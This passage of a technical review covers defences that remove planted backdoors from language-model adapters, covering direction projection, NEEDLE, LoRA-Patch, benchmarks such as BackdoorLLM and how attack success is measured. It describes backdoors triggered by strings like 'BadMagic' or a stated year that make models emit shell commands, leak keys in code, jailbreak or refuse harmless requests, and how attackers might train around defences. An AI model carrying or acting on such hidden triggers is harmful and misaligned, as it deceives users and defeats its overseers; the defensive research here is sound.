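That exception matters because many of the backdoors planted in adapters also produce fixed text, such as an insult or a shell command. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing style. They also found that removing one backdoor tended to remove a second only when it changed the model's activity in nearly the same places, and by nearly the same amounts, as removing the second directly.

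Two features of the experiment limit what it means for adapters. Every trigger was a string of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings. They also updated the whole model on about 84 million tokens for each removal, far more training than most people who download an adapter could run. They add that an attacker who expects decoys could design a backdoor whose internal changes are unlike those of common removals. Iwahana and colleagues raise the same possibility, but neither team tested such an attack.

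## Removing directions instead of components

Cutting a rank channel, a neuron or an attention head removes everything that unit does, for the task as well as the backdoor. Projection removes a direction instead. The defender estimates the direction in which a trigger pushes a module's output, then edits B so that the adapter can no longer write along it:

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

Here u is a column vector of length 1 along the unwanted direction, and I is the identity matrix. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and a column of B is (2, 1), the column's component along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The projection subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to u. Projecting every column this way ensures that the adapter's output has no component along u, whatever the input.

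Removing a direction u is still pruning, but in a basis that the defender chooses from data. Zeroing row j of B, as the decoy method does, is the special case where u points along output coordinate j.

The edit also avoids the rotation problem, because the edited update is (I − uuᵀ)BA, and neither BA nor the outputs used to find u depend on how the attacker split the adapter into B and A. In the earlier two-channel example, projecting out the planted output p leaves the task's part of the adapter intact, even in the rotated form where each channel carried half of each behaviour.

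### Finding the direction

Fu and Gao find a separate u for every module, in four steps:

1. Run the adapted model on 12 clean instructions, then on the same instructions with each of six endings added, which makes 72 longer prompts.
2. In each module, average the adapter's output over the tokens of each prompt, and subtract the average without the ending from the average with it.
3. Subtract the mean of the 72 differences from each of them and compute a singular value decomposition (SVD). This lists perpendicular directions in order of how much the differences vary along them, and u is the first on the list.
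4. Replace B with (I − uuᵀ)B, and leave A and the base model alone.

The whole procedure took 4.8 seconds on a laptop graphics card and involved no training.

Because of the subtraction in step 3, u is the direction along which the 72 changes differ most from one another, not the average change. If every ending shifted every prompt's output by exactly the same vector, the subtraction would leave only zeros. The method therefore relies on the endings shifting outputs in a common direction by different amounts.

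A single direction shared between modules works less well. When Fu and Gao used one for all modules of the same output width, the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 60.4% to 24.2%. The shared directions were almost perpendicular to each module's own direction, and they estimated that at least 98% of the trigger's effect remained. Oddly, ASR still fell by more than half. Removing random directions, which should barely change the adapter, raised it to 72.9%. ASR on these 240 inputs can evidently shift a lot for reasons that have little to do with the direction removed, so a fall to zero is much better evidence than a partial fall.

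### Projection and SVD truncation

On the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing one direction per module reduced ASR to zero. SVD truncation also reduced it to zero. This simpler edit removes the strongest output direction of B and needs no prompts.

| Edit | ASR | Fall in size of B | Perplexity on clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 0% | – |
| Projection, one direction | 0% | 19.0% | 23.3 |
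| SVD truncation, one direction | 0% | 35.6% | 31.2 |
| Zeroing B | 0% | 100% | 24.6 |

Projection also reduced ASR from 70.3% to zero on 50 unseen instructions with 20 endings each. It worked on Qwen models with up to seven billion parameters but failed on one other architecture.

The 19% fall in B's size understates the edit, which removes about 34% of B's squared size. The 58.7% given earlier for the same edit measured how far B moved. The earlier cut of two channels per module shrank B by less, but choosing the number of channels required the trigger, whereas Fu and Gao fixed the number of directions at one beforehand.

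After projection, the model has slightly better perplexity than it does with no working adapter, which none of the channel cuts achieved. On 300 multiple-choice questions, the model scored 41.3% with the poisoned adapter and 38.3% with the projected one, while the base model scored 38.7%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

SVD truncation seems cruder here, but the difference between the two methods is sometimes smaller. On an adapter with three triggers, removing B's strongest direction shrank B by 24.9%, while removing a direction found with harmless endings shrank it by 21.9%.

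The more serious weakness of applying SVD truncation to B is that B's strongest direction depends on how the attacker splits the adapter's weights between B and A. In the two-channel example, the attacker can scale up the task's channel in B and scale it down equally in A. The task output then becomes B's strongest direction, so SVD truncation deletes the task and keeps the backdoor. This rescaling changes neither the module's outputs nor the product BA, so it doesn't affect a direction measured from the outputs or a truncation of BA.

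### Calibrating without the trigger

The six endings in the first step need not include the trigger. Fu and Gao tested their four levels of knowledge on the adapter with three triggers:

| Endings used to find u | ASR, known triggers | ASR, 1,000 unseen inputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.4% | 61.8% | 124.4 |
| All three triggers and three generic strings | 0% | 0% | 29.1 |
| One trigger | 0% | 0.1% | 33.7 |
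| Guessed symbols such as "###" | 0% | 0% | 42.3 |
| Polite phrases such as "thank you" | 0% | 0% | 35.0 |
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 43.7 |

Knowing the triggers made almost no difference to ASR, although it gave the best perplexity. Surprisingly, removing the direction that the defender found using "Thank you" disabled all three triggers, even though the phrase has no obvious connection with a planted shell command.

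The explanation is B's tendency, mentioned earlier, to pull outputs towards its strongest direction. Any B can be written as

B = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ measure strength, the vectors uᵢ are perpendicular output directions, and the vectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions among the r numbers that A produces. Suppose an ending changes those r numbers by c₁ along v₁, c₂ along v₂ and so on. The output then changes by σ₁c₁u₁ + σ₂c₂u₂ + …, which leans towards u₁ because σ₁ is the largest multiplier. The angle θ between the output change and u₁ satisfies

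tan θ ≤ (σ₂/σ₁) × (size of the change outside v₁) / |c₁|

If σ₁ = 3, σ₂ = 2 and the changes along v₁ and v₂ are both 1, the angle is 45 degrees before multiplying by B and 34 degrees after.

The effect is stronger over many prompts, because the SVD ranks directions by squared size. If c₁ and c₂ vary equally and independently, the variation along u₁ exceeds that along u₂ by 9 to 4, so the SVD ranks u₁ first. Whether the variation came from a trigger or from polite behavior has little effect on the ranking.

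Fu and Gao turn this into a theorem with a condition:

σ₁²κ₁ > σ₂²κ⊥

κ₁ is the variance of the changes along v₁, and κ⊥ is the largest variance along any of the other vᵢ. There has to be a gap between the first two singular values, and the gap has to outweigh any tendency of the endings to vary more along the other directions. When the condition holds, the theorem limits the angle between u and u₁:

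sin(angle) ≤ σ₁σ₂‖Σ‖ / (σ₁²κ₁ − σ₂²κ⊥)

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction.

The theorem gives only a weak guarantee. At the median σ₂/σ₁ of 0.67, with all the variances equal, the right-hand side is about 1.2. A sine never exceeds 1, so the theorem rules nothing out in that case. Fu and Gao also report that the tangent inequality held for all 11,880 combinations of module and prompt they checked. The inequality follows from algebra, so the check could only have revealed a bug.

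The measured alignment is better evidence. On the main adapter, u was slightly closer to B's strongest direction, u₁, with polite endings than with real triggers. The median cosines between u and u₁ were 0.92 and 0.88, or angles of about 23 and 28 degrees.

### Why one direction can disable several triggers

The theorem explains why harmless endings can be used to find u₁, but not why the backdoor should depend on u₁. Fu and Gao suggest that the direction acts as a switch from the normal reply to a memorised one, whatever the memorised reply contains.

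They tested this on an adapter with two unrelated backdoors. One trigger produced a shell command and the other a phishing paragraph in Chinese. The first direction still held 81% of the squared size of the trigger differences, and the second held less than 10%. Removing the first direction reduced the two backdoors' ASR from 75% and 100% to zero. Removing two directions shrank B by 32.3% instead of 21.5%, with no added benefit.

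An attacker who expects the defence can try to train around it. Giving an adapter five triggers with five different replies didn't help, since removing one direction still disabled them all. Removing the top direction from time to time during training, which should have pushed the backdoor elsewhere, didn't help either. When Fu and Gao did this more aggressively, every 30 training steps, the adapter never learned the backdoor. The defenders ran these tests themselves, and tried only a few attacks on a very small model.

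The kind of trigger mattered more. This table shows results for several kinds, always with polite endings for calibration:

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | σ₂/σ₁ | Cosine between u and u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment at the end | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary business phrases | 100% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Clause at the start or mid-sentence | 83.3% | 8.3% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Double-negative sentence structure | 100% | 54.2% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
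| Two clauses together, loosely trained | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Two clauses together, strictly trained | 25.0% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Removing one direction was not enough for the syntactic trigger, which rewrites the whole sentence with double negatives. Fu and Gao attribute this to the trigger spreading its effect over several directions.

The defender could not have foreseen this failure from the theorem. The gap between singular values was about the same as for the triggers that projection removed, and calibrating with polite endings estimated u₁ more accurately than in most other rows. The probe found the intended direction, but much of the backdoor lay outside it. We can't tell whether calibrating with double-negative sentences would have found a better single direction, because the comparison used only polite endings. Removing six directions on both sides of the adapter brought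 ASR to zero, but required much more change to the weights.

The two composite triggers are weaker tests than they look. In the loosely trained version, the second clause alone set off the backdoor 91.7% of the time, so the trigger was close to an ordinary ending. The strict version required both clauses, but it set off the backdoor only a quarter of the time before the defence.

### When the task uses the same direction

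Projecting out the trigger's direction harms the task to the extent that the task also writes along that direction. Suppose the trigger writes along u = (1, 0) and the task writes along c = (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Projecting u out of the task output 10c = (6, 8) leaves (0, 8). The squared length falls from 100 to 64, a loss of 36%, which equals the squared cosine, 0.6² = 0.36.

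To protect c, a defender can remove only the part of u that is perpendicular to it. This leaves the task output intact, but a triggered output of (10, 0) becomes (3.6, 4.8), which retains 36% of its squared length. An orthogonal projection that preserves a direction for the task also preserves the backdoor's output along that direction. The conflict is worse in the real adapter than in this example because the average overlap is about 0.55.

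How much projection harms task performance depends on the task. The adapter trained on a fixed heading lost some of its formatting after projection. Its backdoor replaced that same heading with another, so the planted behaviour and the task competed directly. In another adapter, trained on a three-part answer format, projection raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 50.0% to 91.7%, above the base model's 83.3%.

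A more general problem is that using polite endings identifies the strongest direction of any adapter, poisoned or not. Fu and Gao applied the method to the clean adapter that had learned to answer in short commands. The average reply grew from 56 characters to 119, three quarters of the way back to the base model's length. They conclude that a defender should first have some evidence that an adapter is poisoned. This is sensible, but the defender must then detect a backdoor without its trigger.

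### Comparing the adapter with a clean one

A clean reference can be used to separate backdoor directions from task directions. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built one with few resources. Their models answer questions about images, and their "adapter" is the small network that passes image features to the language model. Unlike a low-rank adapter, it has ordinary full-size weight matrices.

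They took the original weights of that network and trained them on clean examples for between two and 16 steps. They then compared the five strongest input directions of this clean update with the five strongest of the suspicious one. The comparison yields five principal angles, where an angle near zero means that both updates use a direction and an angle near 90 degrees means that only one does. With each of six attacks, most angles were below 30 degrees and one was above 70. The method removes every direction with an angle above 50 degrees:

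W′ = W − ΔW DDᵀ

The columns of D are the suspicious input directions. The matrix multiplies ΔW from the right, so this edit stops the update from responding to a feature in its input, whereas Fu and Gao's edit stops it from writing a feature to its output.

Removing those directions brought ASR to zero on the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Keeping them and discarding the rest of the update left only a weak backdoor. The backdoor therefore requires these directions but also uses what the network learned for its task. Two steps of clean training, on eight examples each, were enough to find the directions, which had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

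This approach may be harder to use on low-rank adapters. Yang and colleagues start the clean training from the same weights the attacker started from, but a low-rank adapter starts from random numbers in A, which largely determine the input directions it can use early in training. Two clean adapters with different random starts might share few input directions, and then almost every angle would look suspicious. A defender could avoid this problem by training the reference as a full weight update, but nobody in these studies tried it. The defender also needs to know the adapter's task well enough to find clean examples of it.

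### Projecting on both sides

Li and Kim, in a 2026 paper on null-space projection, edit the input and output sides of an adapter together. Fu and Gao give the formula as

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

The columns of U and V are the output and input directions to remove, respectively. After the edit, the adapter's weight update ΔW′ maps the directions in V to zero.

Fu and Gao reproduced the method in two versions, and both reduced ASR to zero. One version takes U and V from the strongest singular component of ΔW. This makes the second projection redundant, because the left-hand projection removes σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and the rest of ΔW already maps v₁ to zero. The edit is equivalent to truncating the SVD of BA, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker factored the adapter. It removes 44.6% of ΔW's squared size in the average module.

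The other version takes U from changes in the module's output and V from changes in its input. An output direction describes what the backdoor adds to the output, and an input direction describes what it responds to in the input. There is no reason to expect the two measurements to identify the same singular component. Neither version prevented the backdoor from coming back after brief retraining.

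### NEEDLE and the protection of refusals

A defender who knows the trigger can measure the backdoor's direction much more precisely. Kim and colleagues assume this knowledge in NEEDLE, the defence they compared with the decoy method. They run 100 prompts with and without the trigger and average the residual stream over the reply tokens in each case. They take the difference between the two averages as the starting point for u, then subtract the part that lies along the average for ordinary replies.

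The results depend heavily on which tokens are measured. In a simplified version of the method, averaging over the whole reply left an attack success rate of 5.5% on Gemma, while using only the last token of the prompt left it at 100%. Fu and Gao's method measures only the prompt, so it might miss a backdoor like this.

Simply projecting out u on Gemma 3 4B with an insult backdoor cut ASR from 100% to 5.5%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse. Most of this overlap was easy to miss because the cosine was only 0.11 with the main refusal direction, compared with 0.40 with a set of four.

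NEEDLE therefore protects all four. If the columns of R are the refusal directions, the edit to an output matrix W is

n = (I − RRᵀ)u
W′ = W − n(uᵀW)/‖n‖²

The protective projection in the previous example removed only the component along n. NEEDLE instead removes the entire component along u, by adding the multiple of n that cancels it. With c = (0.6, 0.8) as the refusal direction, a triggered output of (10, 0) becomes (0, 7.5). Its component along u is now zero, and its component along c is still 6.

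However, an output of length 7.5 remains, in a direction the model wasn't using. This remainder grows with the overlap. For refusal backdoors on Qwen, the usual estimate of u had a cosine of 0.86 with the refusal directions, which would leave a remainder 1.7 times as long as the original push. For those attacks, Kim and colleagues estimate u by placing the same ordinary reply after both the plain and the triggered prompt, so the difference reflects the trigger more than the act of refusing.

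The method edits the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices in layers 12 to 34, one layer at a time. Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so the method fits a small correction after each edit to restore the refusal components. On the insult backdoor, the full method raised harmful answers by 5.8 points instead of 14. Starting at layer 1 removed what remained of the backdoor but lowered the model's benchmark performance by 4.1%, compared with 0.2% when starting at layer 12.

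The table gives ASR after NEEDLE and after a baseline that is also given the trigger. The baseline inserts the trigger into 100 ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the model to answer them normally.

| Planted behaviour and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, fine-tuning | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 3.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
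| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Secret key in code, "BadMagic" | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Secret key in code, year | 0% | 91.5% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Mean | 1.7% | 29.4% | 5.0% | 29.6% |

Before any defence, the means were 99.5% on Gemma and 99.1% on Qwen, so NEEDLE removed nearly all of the planted behaviour. It did worst on refusal backdoors, as expected of a method built to preserve refusals.

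Comparing averages overstates NEEDLE's advantage, though. That advantage comes entirely from the code backdoors, which respond only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts to estimate u, but fine-tuned the baseline on general instructions, few of which would have set off the backdoor. On the other four attacks, fine-tuning did as well as NEEDLE or better in nearly every case, although it changed the model's word-by-word predictions for ordinary prompts several times more.

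NEEDLE also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, where it cut ASR from 100% to 0.5%, and on two models whose attackers had trained all the weights. Apart from needing a known trigger, its main drawback for cleaning an adapter is that it edits the output matrices of the whole model, including the base weights.

### Steering at run time

LoRA-Patch, from Huo and colleagues, needs no trigger and edits no weights. It steers the model while it runs. For both the base model and the adapted one, the defender averages the residual stream over harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones, which gives each model's refusal direction. The patch then changes the residual stream h in the last eight layers to

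h′ = h + 1.1f + 0.6g

where f is the base model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The vector g is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to f, also scaled to length 1. Its purpose is to fit the push to the adapter's own version of refusal.

The method adds a direction and removes nothing. The backdoor still pushes towards a harmful answer, and the patch pushes back. On the five jailbreak attacks described earlier, the averages were:

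| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Mathematics accuracy before | Mathematics accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

This is much better than the result of Wanda pruning on the same adapters, but the attacks still succeed 39% to 50% of the time. The patch did worse with adapters trained for commonsense questions, and on Mistral it lowered ASR only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

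Part of the shortfall may come from the choice of harmless prompts. The main results use mathematics problems. When Huo and colleagues used general instructions instead on Llama-3-8B, average ASR fell to 22.8% and accuracy rose slightly. Steering more strongly, by raising the two constants to 1.3 and 0.8, cut ASR for the odd-word trigger from 22.2% to 10.1% but also lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 66.3%. Steering the middle layers brought both ASR and accuracy to zero because the model stopped working.

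An attacker can also prepare for the patch. Huo and colleagues trained adapters with a penalty for moving the refusal direction away from the base model's, which raised ASR after patching from 21.2% to 60.6% on the odd-word attack. The patch can only help against a backdoor that suppresses refusal. If the planted behaviour is a refusal, a push towards refusing would presumably make it worse.

Fu and Gao report results for both NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch on their own small adapter, but they rewrote each method as an edit to B, so the results should be read with caution. Their version of NEEDLE is the edit that protected the main clean direction and left an ASR of 27.5%. It doesn't protect refusals, and it leaves part of the trigger direction in place, whereas the original formula removes all of it.

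Their version of LoRA-Patch reached 0%, far better than the original did on larger models. It first projects out the trigger direction, as their own method does, and then strengthens the clean direction. The original skips the projection, so its reported 39% to 50% is a better estimate of what steering achieves.

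## How removal is measured

Setting the adapter's B matrix to zero also brings the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, so a low ASR means little without other measurements. ASR can also misstate how much of the backdoor remains if the test prompts are too few or too similar to the calibration set, or if the scoring counts only one exact sentence. A separate test is needed to check whether a backdoor returns after further training.

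### Choosing the triggered prompts

An edit can fit the prompts the defender used to compute it, so it should be tested on different ones. Fu and Gao built their 240-input test from the same 12 instructions they had used for calibration. They therefore added a test of 50 unseen instructions, each with 20 endings, to rule out the possibility that the edit worked only on the original 12.

Those 1,000 inputs are weaker evidence than 1,000 unrelated prompts would be, because each instruction appears 20 times. If a triggered prompt succeeds with probability p, then n independent prompts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 5% level, a run of n failures rules out only values of p above

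1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no test prompt sets off the backdoor, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts, 5.8% for 50 and 22% for 12. Fu and Gao's prompts repeat the same 50 instructions with different endings, so they count results by instruction. Before the defence, at least 36 of the 50 instructions set off the backdoor with some ending, and afterwards none did. But several of their other results come from only 12 prompts, and a score of zero out of 12 is compatible with a trigger that still works one time in five.

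The test also needs varied wordings of the trigger. Lelle's longer trigger, a sentence claiming authorisation by an "admin token", still worked after small changes of wording but was sensitive to capitalisation, so a tester who typed it in the wrong case might have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

Averaging over wordings can hide whether the attacker's exact trigger still works. On Spark-X2.6-4B, where projection failed, the average attack success rate over the 20 endings was 17.5% before the edit and 16.2% after it. Someone who saw only the second number might think that only a weak backdoor remained, although the original trigger still worked every time. It is safer to report results for the exact trigger and its variants separately.

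The measured ASR also depends on numerical precision. Many people run models with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Fu and Gao report an ASR of 50% on the exact trigger and 6.7% over the 20 endings at 16-bit precision, compared with 100% and 34.2% at 4-bit precision. A defender should therefore test the model at the precision at which it will run.

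### The BackdoorLLM benchmark

Defences that work on one kind of trigger often fail on another, as projection did with double negatives. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, assembled a public benchmark so that researchers could test defences on the same range of attacks. It has eight attacks in four families:

- Data poisoning, with five attacks, trains the model on examples that pair a trigger with the planted answer.
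- Weight poisoning edits the model's parameters directly.
- Hidden-state attacks add a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs.
- Chain-of-thought attacks put misleading worked reasoning into the prompt.

Li and colleagues used low-rank adapters only for data poisoning, so that family is the one most relevant here. Pruning an adapter couldn't stop a chain-of-thought attack, because the attack is in the prompt. The five data-poisoning attacks differ in what sets them off:

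| Attack | Trigger |
|---|---|
| BadNets | A single word |
| VPI (virtual prompt injection) | A topic, such as OpenAI |
| Sleeper | A short phrase, such as a stated year |
| MTBA (multi-trigger) | Any one of several triggers |
| CTBA (composite trigger) | Several pieces in different parts of the prompt, all required |

The planted behaviours include jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests, insults or slanted opinions ("sentiment steering"), and wrong labels in a classification task. The benchmark also includes seven defences, which Li and colleagues found largely ineffective, especially against jailbreaks.

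Some of these backdoors rarely work even without a defence. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the refusal backdoors succeeded 92% of the time on average, but the sentiment backdoors succeeded only 33% of the time, and the Sleeper sentiment backdoor only 5%. A defence that reduces that 5% to zero has achieved almost nothing. Averages over several attacks should therefore appear alongside each attack's success rate without a defence.

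### Measuring without the trigger

BackdoorLLM reports the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the trigger, both before and after poisoning. The rate can be high even before poisoning. The original Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 83% of harmful requests with the trigger present. After poisoning, the average rate was 89% with the trigger and 58% without it. A repair that perfectly restored the original Mistral would therefore still leave a jailbreak ASR of 83%.

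Classifiers have the same issue. Researchers usually score them by the label flip rate (LFR), which *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) defines for sentences that don't belong to the attacker's chosen class:

LFR = triggered sentences that the model puts in the attacker's class ÷ all triggered sentences tested

In that study, a poisoned classifier had an LFR of 100%, while a clean one had an LFR of 4.2% because it made ordinary mistakes. A defence should therefore aim for 4.2% on that test. The head-pruning results for BERT have no such reference point.

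Measuring without the trigger can change what a result means. Obidov and colleagues compared their LoRAScan detector with defences that modify the model, using 75 poisoned adapters from BackdoorLLM. These are the shares of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered, averaged over the five jailbreak attacks:

| Defence | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 51.9% | 51.9% |
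| Wanda pruning | 90.9% | 50.5% |
| LoRAScan | 0.4% | 2.6% |

After fine-tuning, the trigger no longer made any difference, but the model now answered half of all harmful requests with or without it. Judged by the first column alone, fine-tuning would seem to have removed about 40% of the backdoor. The result depends on the model, since the same treatment reduced the rates with and without the trigger to about 2% on Vicuna-13B.

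In the Wanda row, the rate of harmful answers without a trigger rose from 2.6% to 50.5%, which also supports the earlier suspicion that pruning the combined weights can damage the base model's refusals.

### When the planted sentence changes its wording

For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the simplest way to compute the attack success rate (ASR) is to search each answer for that reply. A defence then gets credit whenever the exact words are missing, even if the answer paraphrases them.

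Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, traced backdoors to particular attention heads and tried two ways of suppressing them. The first, ablation, sets the output of the most important heads to zero. The second adds up those heads' average activations on poisoned inputs to form a "backdoor vector" v, and uses it to change the activations h of one layer:

h′ = h + λv

According to *SafeSeek* (2026), a positive λ strengthens the backdoor and a negative λ weakens it. ICML lists the paper under a later title, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

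A 2026 replication repeated both methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the planted reply was "I am sorry. I can not help with that". To rank the heads, the replication ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output with its average on poisoned prompts, and recorded how much more likely the planted reply became. It then ablated the top-ranked heads and tested the model on 256 triggered prompts that it had not seen in training. Scored by the exact sentence, the results were:

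| Heads ablated | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 84.4% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 82.8% |
| 16 | 98.1% | 84.8% |
| 32 | 65.2% | 74.2% |

These figures are close to the original study's for the same backdoor, except for Qwen2.5 with 32 heads ablated, where Yu and colleagues found 90.6%. On Llama-2 with 32 heads ablated, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time when every refusal was counted as a success. Counting only answers that contained the planted sentence makes the ablation appear to remove roughly 30% of the backdoor. Of the 89 answers without that sentence, 58 contained a variation on "We are sorry", and nearly all the others were also refusals.

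The replication had an AI judge sort every answer into one of four groups. "Good" answers were accurate and appropriate. "Strange" ones contained a suitable answer but also something irrelevant or a small typing error. "Wrong" ones were false, off the point or broke an instruction, and the last group consisted of refusals. From the good answers it computed a behavioural attack success rate:

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal ÷ share of good answers expected)

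The expected share comes from a baseline without the trigger. It is below 100% because a seven-billion-parameter model makes some mistakes even without the trigger. If a defence leaves half of the answers normal and turns the other half into refusals worded differently from the planted one, ASR is 0 and BASR is 50%.

The backdoor vector had looked like the better method, and the new measure cut its apparent success by more than half:

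| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers after removal | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| BASR after removal | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in ASR | 95% | 75% |
| Reduction in BASR | 46% | 28% |

Even the 46% for Llama-2 is too favorable, because it and the 95% seem to describe different layers. ASR was lowest when the vector acted on layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were just "Sorry. I can not help with that." The share of good answers was highest at layer 11, about ten times its level at layer 20. At layer 20, only about 3% of answers would be good, and BASR would fall by about 5%. A defender who chose the layer by ASR would have picked layer 20, where the model was still almost useless whenever the trigger appeared.

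BASR doesn't distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage done by the defence. An edit that turned every answer into nonsense would have a BASR of 100%, even if it had completely removed the planted refusal. BASR is best read as a measure of how fully the model returns to normal, alongside the refusal rate, which measures the backdoor more directly.

The replication found that ablation also harmed responses to ordinary prompts. On Qwen2.5, answers got worse from the second ablated head onwards, although ASR didn't fall until the fourth. Both models began to refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger. An ICLR 2026 reviewer had complained that the original study didn't report such effects, and pointed out that reducing ASR to zero is trivial if nobody checks whether the model still works.

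It is uncertain how far these numbers generalise, because the replication covers one backdoor, two models of similar size and one set of 256 prompts. A planted refusal is also the kind of behaviour a text search is most likely to miss, because a model can refuse in many ways. This may be less of a problem for a planted shell command, since a garbled command often won't run.

The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, is a smaller concern. The replication's author labelled 280 answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on 24. After rechecking those 24, the author decided that the judge had been wrong in 13 cases and the hand label in 11. The recheck wasn't blind, because the author read the judge's reasons. Still, an error rate of around 5% can't account for a drop from 95% to 46%.

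### Ability, safety and shift in output

The tests so far mostly concern the backdoor. Kim and colleagues, in their comparison of NEEDLE with other defences, also measured what each one did to the rest of the model. Besides ASR, they recorded four things:

- The accidental trigger rate is the share of prompts without a trigger that produce the planted reply.
- Capability loss is the average relative fall in scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and following instructions, plus programming for the code backdoors.
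- The safety change is the rise, in percentage points, in the share of harmful requests that the model answers.
- KL divergence measures how far the model's word-by-word predictions move on ordinary prompts.

A language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the model before the defence assigns P(v) and the model after it assigns Q(v), the divergence at that point in the text is

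KL = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With only two possible tokens, a change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% gives 0.9 × log 1.5 + 0.1 × log 0.25, or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. Kim and colleagues averaged this over the tokens of responses to clean prompts. For Gemma 3 4B, the means over six backdoors were:

| Defence | ASR | Accidental triggers | Capability loss | Rise in harmful answers | KL |
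|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.3% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3% | 0.8% | −0.8% | 1.4 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuning with the known trigger | 29.4% | 0.3% | −0.7% | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| Decoy method | 37.6% | 0.5% | −1.6% | 6.5 | 0.73 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 0.3% | 14.8% | 19.8 | 0.64 |

The results for CROW, a defence that fine-tunes the model so that its activations point in similar directions from one layer to the next, show why the columns besides attack success rate (ASR) are useful. CROW is a close second by ASR, but it reduces the model's measured ability by nearly 15% and makes it answer about 20 more of every hundred harmful requests.

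KL divergence picks up changes that the other tests miss. Clean fine-tuning slightly improved Gemma's test scores while moving its predictions about 18 times as far as NEEDLE did. This leaves the user with a noticeably different model, though the change isn't necessarily harmful. A low KL doesn't show that a defence works, because a defence that changes nothing has a KL of zero and leaves the backdoor in place.

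The safety change can be positive or negative, so its average can hide differences between backdoors. On Qwen3, NEEDLE reduced harmful answers by an average of 3.7 per hundred requests, but the rate fell by 28.5 points for one of the six backdoors and rose by an average of 1.2 points for the other five.

### Comparing with the base model

General tests can't establish that an adapter still performs the task it was trained for, since the base model may pass them without it. After projection, Fu and Gao's main adapter scored close to the base model on both perplexity and the 300 multiple-choice questions. They reasonably take the multiple-choice result as a sign that projection did no detectable harm to general reasoning. But neither result shows that the adapter kept anything it had learned, because removing the adapter entirely would have given nearly the same scores.

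Two models can also have similar total scores but answer individual questions differently. The base model and the projected adapter differed on 39 of the 300 questions, of which one got 20 right and the other got 19.

A more informative measure is the share of the adapter's effect that remains:

share kept = (score after defence − base score) ÷ (score of original adapter − base score)

Masiak and colleagues used the same idea to measure how much of an adapter's improvement in following instructions remained after they removed a circuit. The formula gives a useful ratio only when the adapter and the base model score clearly differently on the test. On multiple-choice questions, the poisoned adapter and the base model scored too similarly for the ratio to mean much.

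Fu and Gao's test of the fixed heading meets this condition, because the original adapter always produced the heading and the base model never did. The share kept is therefore the share of answers that still have the heading, which was 86% after projection. Cutting four channels by activation kept the heading in four more answers out of 50, a difference that could easily be chance. This is direct evidence that a skill can survive the removal of a backdoor, though it comes from one small model, an easy skill and a weak backdoor.

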